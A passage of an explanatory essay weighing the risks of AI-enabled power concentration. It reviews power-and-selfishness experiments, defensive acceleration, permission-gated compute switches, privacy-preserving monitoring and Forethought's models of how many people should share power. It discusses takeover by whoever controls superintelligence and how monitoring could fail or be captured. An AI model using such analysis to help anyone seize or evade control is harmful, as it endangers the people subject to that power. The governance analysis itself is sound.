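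Herd replied to the commenter that the ruler would not need to change, because a ruler who cared even slightly more about other people's happiness than about their suffering could just tell his AI to improve their lives. A reader of the longer essay objected that this misunderstands evil, since evil people are often willing to do others great harm for a small gain. Herd answered that material gains would no longer matter to someone whose AI could produce anything.

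But some things would stay scarce. Only one person can be the most admired in the world, and another commenter noted that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A ruler might silence his critics for that reason alone. He might also force his religion or ideology on people because he sincerely believed it would help them. Although abundance would make food and housing cheap to give away, it would not make him more willing to tolerate disobedience.

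### What experiments on power have found

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested whether power makes people more selfish. They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided how to split real money with one or three anonymous followers, who had no say.

By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points and reduce the followers' combined total by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take 150 extra points and reduce the followers' combined total by 180.

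Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later used almost the same design with new students and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders took extra money at their followers' expense. (The figures for the first experiment come from its statistical model.)

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
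| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The fourth option led to more selfish choices in both experiments, while extra followers did so only in the first. Neither result necessarily means that power changed anyone's character. The fourth option tripled what a leader could take, so the temptation was greater. With three followers, taking 60 points meant taking only 20 from each, which may have made the harm seem smaller.

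Bendahan and colleagues ran a second experiment to see what happened over time. They first asked students what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose an option that hurt the followers. Then 168 of the students led groups for 15 rounds. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the fourth option. Among leaders who had originally rejected the selfish options, 47% of those without extra power avoided them throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Students who scored higher on honesty started out less selfish, but it did not protect them from the effect of gaining power.

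Other experiments fit Herd's view better. In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues studied a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the recipient can reject the offer. Proposers offered less as the recipient became weaker. But when the recipient had no power at all, offers went up again, because the proposers felt responsible for someone who depended on them completely. The recipients did not expect this and would have preferred to have some power.

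Insecurity can also make leaders behave worse. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments in which most leaders served their group's goals. When leaders might lose their position, those with a strong desire to dominate became more selfish and kept a skilled group member from having any influence. This supports Herd's claim that rulers behave better when they are secure. However, the selfish behaviour disappeared when the group faced a rival group, so competition from outside the group may restrain a leader.

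Being watched seems to matter as well. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of feeling powerful on helping or sharing. But when other people could see what they did, those who felt powerful were more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. When nobody could see, they were less helpful by 0.37, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. An absolute ruler's subjects could see much of what he did, but he would not need their approval, so it is unclear which result would apply to him.

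A larger review of more than 400 studies and nearly 270,000 people found that power makes people act more boldly, both in helping others and in aggression, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). Tyler Sabey, who led the review, compares power to caffeine because it strengthens what is already there. On this view, power might make a kind ruler more generous and a cruel one more dangerous, but it would not rid either of their faults.

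Evidence weakly supports the idea that people give more when they can afford to. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. Rich people still compete with one another, however.

### How far the evidence reaches

The students controlled modest sums for a short time, whereas a superintelligence's owner might rule for centuries. But the students resembled a secure ruler in one respect, because their followers could not punish or replace them. Many still took the money, so freedom from fear is not enough to make people generous. Herd can fairly reply that the students could gain only at someone else's expense, while his ruler would already have everything. An experiment to test that reply would have to give people power over others but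 no material reason to exploit them.

Real dictators are a closer match in some ways. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, found that repression increases as power within a dictatorship becomes more concentrated in one person. *The Personalist Penalty* found that whenever autocracies' economies grew more slowly than those of democracies, the difference came mainly from regimes built around one person, partly because they provided poor public services. Herd would say, correctly, that such rulers still feared coups and needed money.

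The evidence therefore counts against the idea that power corrupts everyone, but it doesn't show that secure power improves people. Nobody has observed a person with absolute, permanent power. Someone with a gloomier view of human nature than Herd's could accept every study above and still put the chance of a good outcome far below 90%.

### Whether everyone's defences would keep up

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd argues that wide distribution would be even more dangerous because it would create a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once. In a repeated dilemma, players can punish cheating in the next round, which gives everyone a reason to cooperate. But an owner who secretly had his AI improve itself, invent new weapons and attack first might win so completely that there would be no next round.

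Defence would also have to work against every kind of weapon. Suppose AI made ten new kinds possible, and each had an independent 90% chance of being adequately defended against in time. The chance of adequate defence against all ten would be about 35%. If some weapon had no good defence, somebody would have to stop people from building it. Herd expects factories and computers to become smaller and easier to hide, so stopping people would eventually require watching nearly everything. Whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that distributing power was supposed to avoid.

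According to cousin_it, the power needed to threaten the whole world keeps rising, because everyone else's technology improves too. Someone's AI could find a cure for a virus that another person made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. A commenter objected that weapons of mass destruction have become easier to build, and that a single one without a defence would be enough. But cousin_it doubts this trend, because only powerful states can build nuclear weapons, and such states could already kill huge numbers of people in the time of the Mongols.

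How fast a defence reaches people matters as much as how fast someone invents it. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators did not authorise it until December. If an outbreak doubles every three days, it grows about a thousandfold in a month and a millionfold in two. AI might invent a cure in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

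The risk also depends on how many people have access. The low end of Bostrom's guess is one would-be destroyer per million people, or 8,000 worldwide. If each tried once, keeping the chance of any success near 5%, the middle of Herd's range for a horrible ruler, would require defences that let through only about one attempt in 156,000. If just a million people had access, there would be one attempt on average, and stopping 95% of attempts would be enough.

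In several of cousin_it's examples, the defender is a stronger party, such as the police or the US National Security Agency, so the world cousin_it describes is not one of equals. Herd points out that an actor strong enough to prevent every superweapon could probably also crush everyone who has a weaker AI. Weaker AIs might still make oppression harder, as private guns might, but he doubts this would matter to a ruler who didn't need people's loyalty.

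### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023 as an alternative both to unrestricted progress and to central control. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as indoor air filters, better vaccines and software that is harder to hack. These would protect people without anybody having to decide who can be trusted with power. Air filters would also work against a new virus while a vaccine was still in development.

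Herd thinks this could help for a while but doubts it can work in the long run, since attackers would need to win in only one area. It can also be hard to speed up defence without helping attackers, as with AI that finds flaws in software.

There may also be too little time to build good defences before superintelligence arrives, a worry Buterin took up in 2025. He suggested that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Like the switches Brundage describes, this would rely on chips that need regular permission to run. Three international bodies would all have to sign that permission every week. The system would be harder to abuse because the same permission would cover every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and spare another's. However, any one of them could still halt AI everywhere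 by refusing to sign.

### Monitoring without a single controller

A shared monitoring system might catch people building dangerous weapons without letting anyone see everything about everybody. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes several technologies that could help. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory could use one to prove that its orders contained nothing on a list of banned DNA sequences, while keeping the orders secret.

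Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Suppose three monitors want to know how much of a dangerous chemical two laboratories bought in total. The first bought 12 units, and splits that number into 40, −35 and 7. The second bought 5, and splits it into −10, 22 and −7. Each monitor gets one number from each laboratory and adds the two together:

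| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 40 | −35 | 7 | 12 |
| Second laboratory | −10 | 22 | −7 | 5 |
| Sum | 30 | −13 | 0 | 17 |

If the monitors share only their sums, they learn that the laboratories bought 17 units in total but not how much each bought. Real systems choose the pieces at random, so one piece reveals nothing by itself. All three monitors would have to cheat together to recover either laboratory's figure.

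However, the mathematics cannot verify that a laboratory reported its purchases honestly, or detect one that never registered. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also acknowledges that privacy-preserving systems are currently much harder and more costly to use than ordinary ones.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people were preparing an attack. A system that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would flag about 800,000 innocent people along with 7,920 attackers. Someone would have to investigate everyone flagged, though only about 1% would be guilty. Bostrom's safeguard of requiring several parties' permission would at least stop a single official from using the system against his enemies.

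Herd accepts that a jointly run system of this kind might be possible. Its members, like the neighbours of a hell polis, would still need enough combined force to act on what they found.

Another commenter suggested giving people wide access to superintelligence but not full control over it. AI companies already let most people who can pay use their best public models, while refusing dangerous requests. In future, voters could choose the restrictions, and no single company or head of state could remove them. People would get most of the benefits without each having a machine that would build any weapon they asked for. But the arrangement would depend on the security of the shared AI, because anyone who captured it would become a dominant actor.

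### How many people should share power

The debaters compared rule by one person with power shared among nearly everyone, but the number of people sharing power could also fall in between. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how many people would have to share power for the future to be close to the best possible one. Its simple models suggest between 10,000 and a million, as long as those people differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do.

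In one of these models, a few powerholders want to use the universe's resources in the morally best way. Forethought calls them "bodhisattvas". A few "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible with that. Everyone else is an "easygoer", who is content with a good life in our own galaxy and leaves distant galaxies to the bodhisattvas and rivals. If B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals, the future has B / (B + R) of its possible value.

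Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A single ruler would almost certainly be neither. With more powerholders, the chance of having at least one bodhisattva grows, until the average share levels off at one half. Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom could reduce the value to zero. The table shows the expected share with and without them:

| Number of powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people |
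|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | about 0.002% |

The best number of people to include depends heavily on how common destroyers are and on whether one person could destroy everything, which Forethought thinks is rather unlikely. If nobody could, including more people would carry no penalty.

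Forethought gives two other reasons to share power. One is that people may all care a little about the same goal, such as preventing suffering, and can agree to fund it together even if each cares far more about some private project. If everyone values a unit of spending on the shared goal at a thousandth of a unit on their own project, a deal in which each person gives one unit becomes worthwhile once there are 1,000 of them. The combined spending is then worth at least as much to each person as the unit they gave up.

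Powerholders may also think more clearly if they have equals who can disagree with them. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. Even a small council might therefore solve much of the flattery problem, provided its members argued with one another.

The model measures something different from Herd's 90–99%, so the two do not directly contradict each other. If a ruler made everyone on Earth rich and happy and left the distant galaxies empty, Herd would call the outcome good, but it would score close to zero in the model. Herd himself thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because averaging its members' wishes would dilute those of a sadist.

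Forethought stresses that its numbers are very sensitive to guesses, such as how many people would reach the right moral views after reflection. Its models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the chance that the worst people will seize it. Forethought thinks including these would favour sharing power more widely, and that the best number of powerholders is probably higher than the models suggest. The assumption that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people is especially doubtful for small groups. Fifty officials who seized power together would probably be old colleagues with similar beliefs, so there might be little more disagreement among them than under a single ruler.
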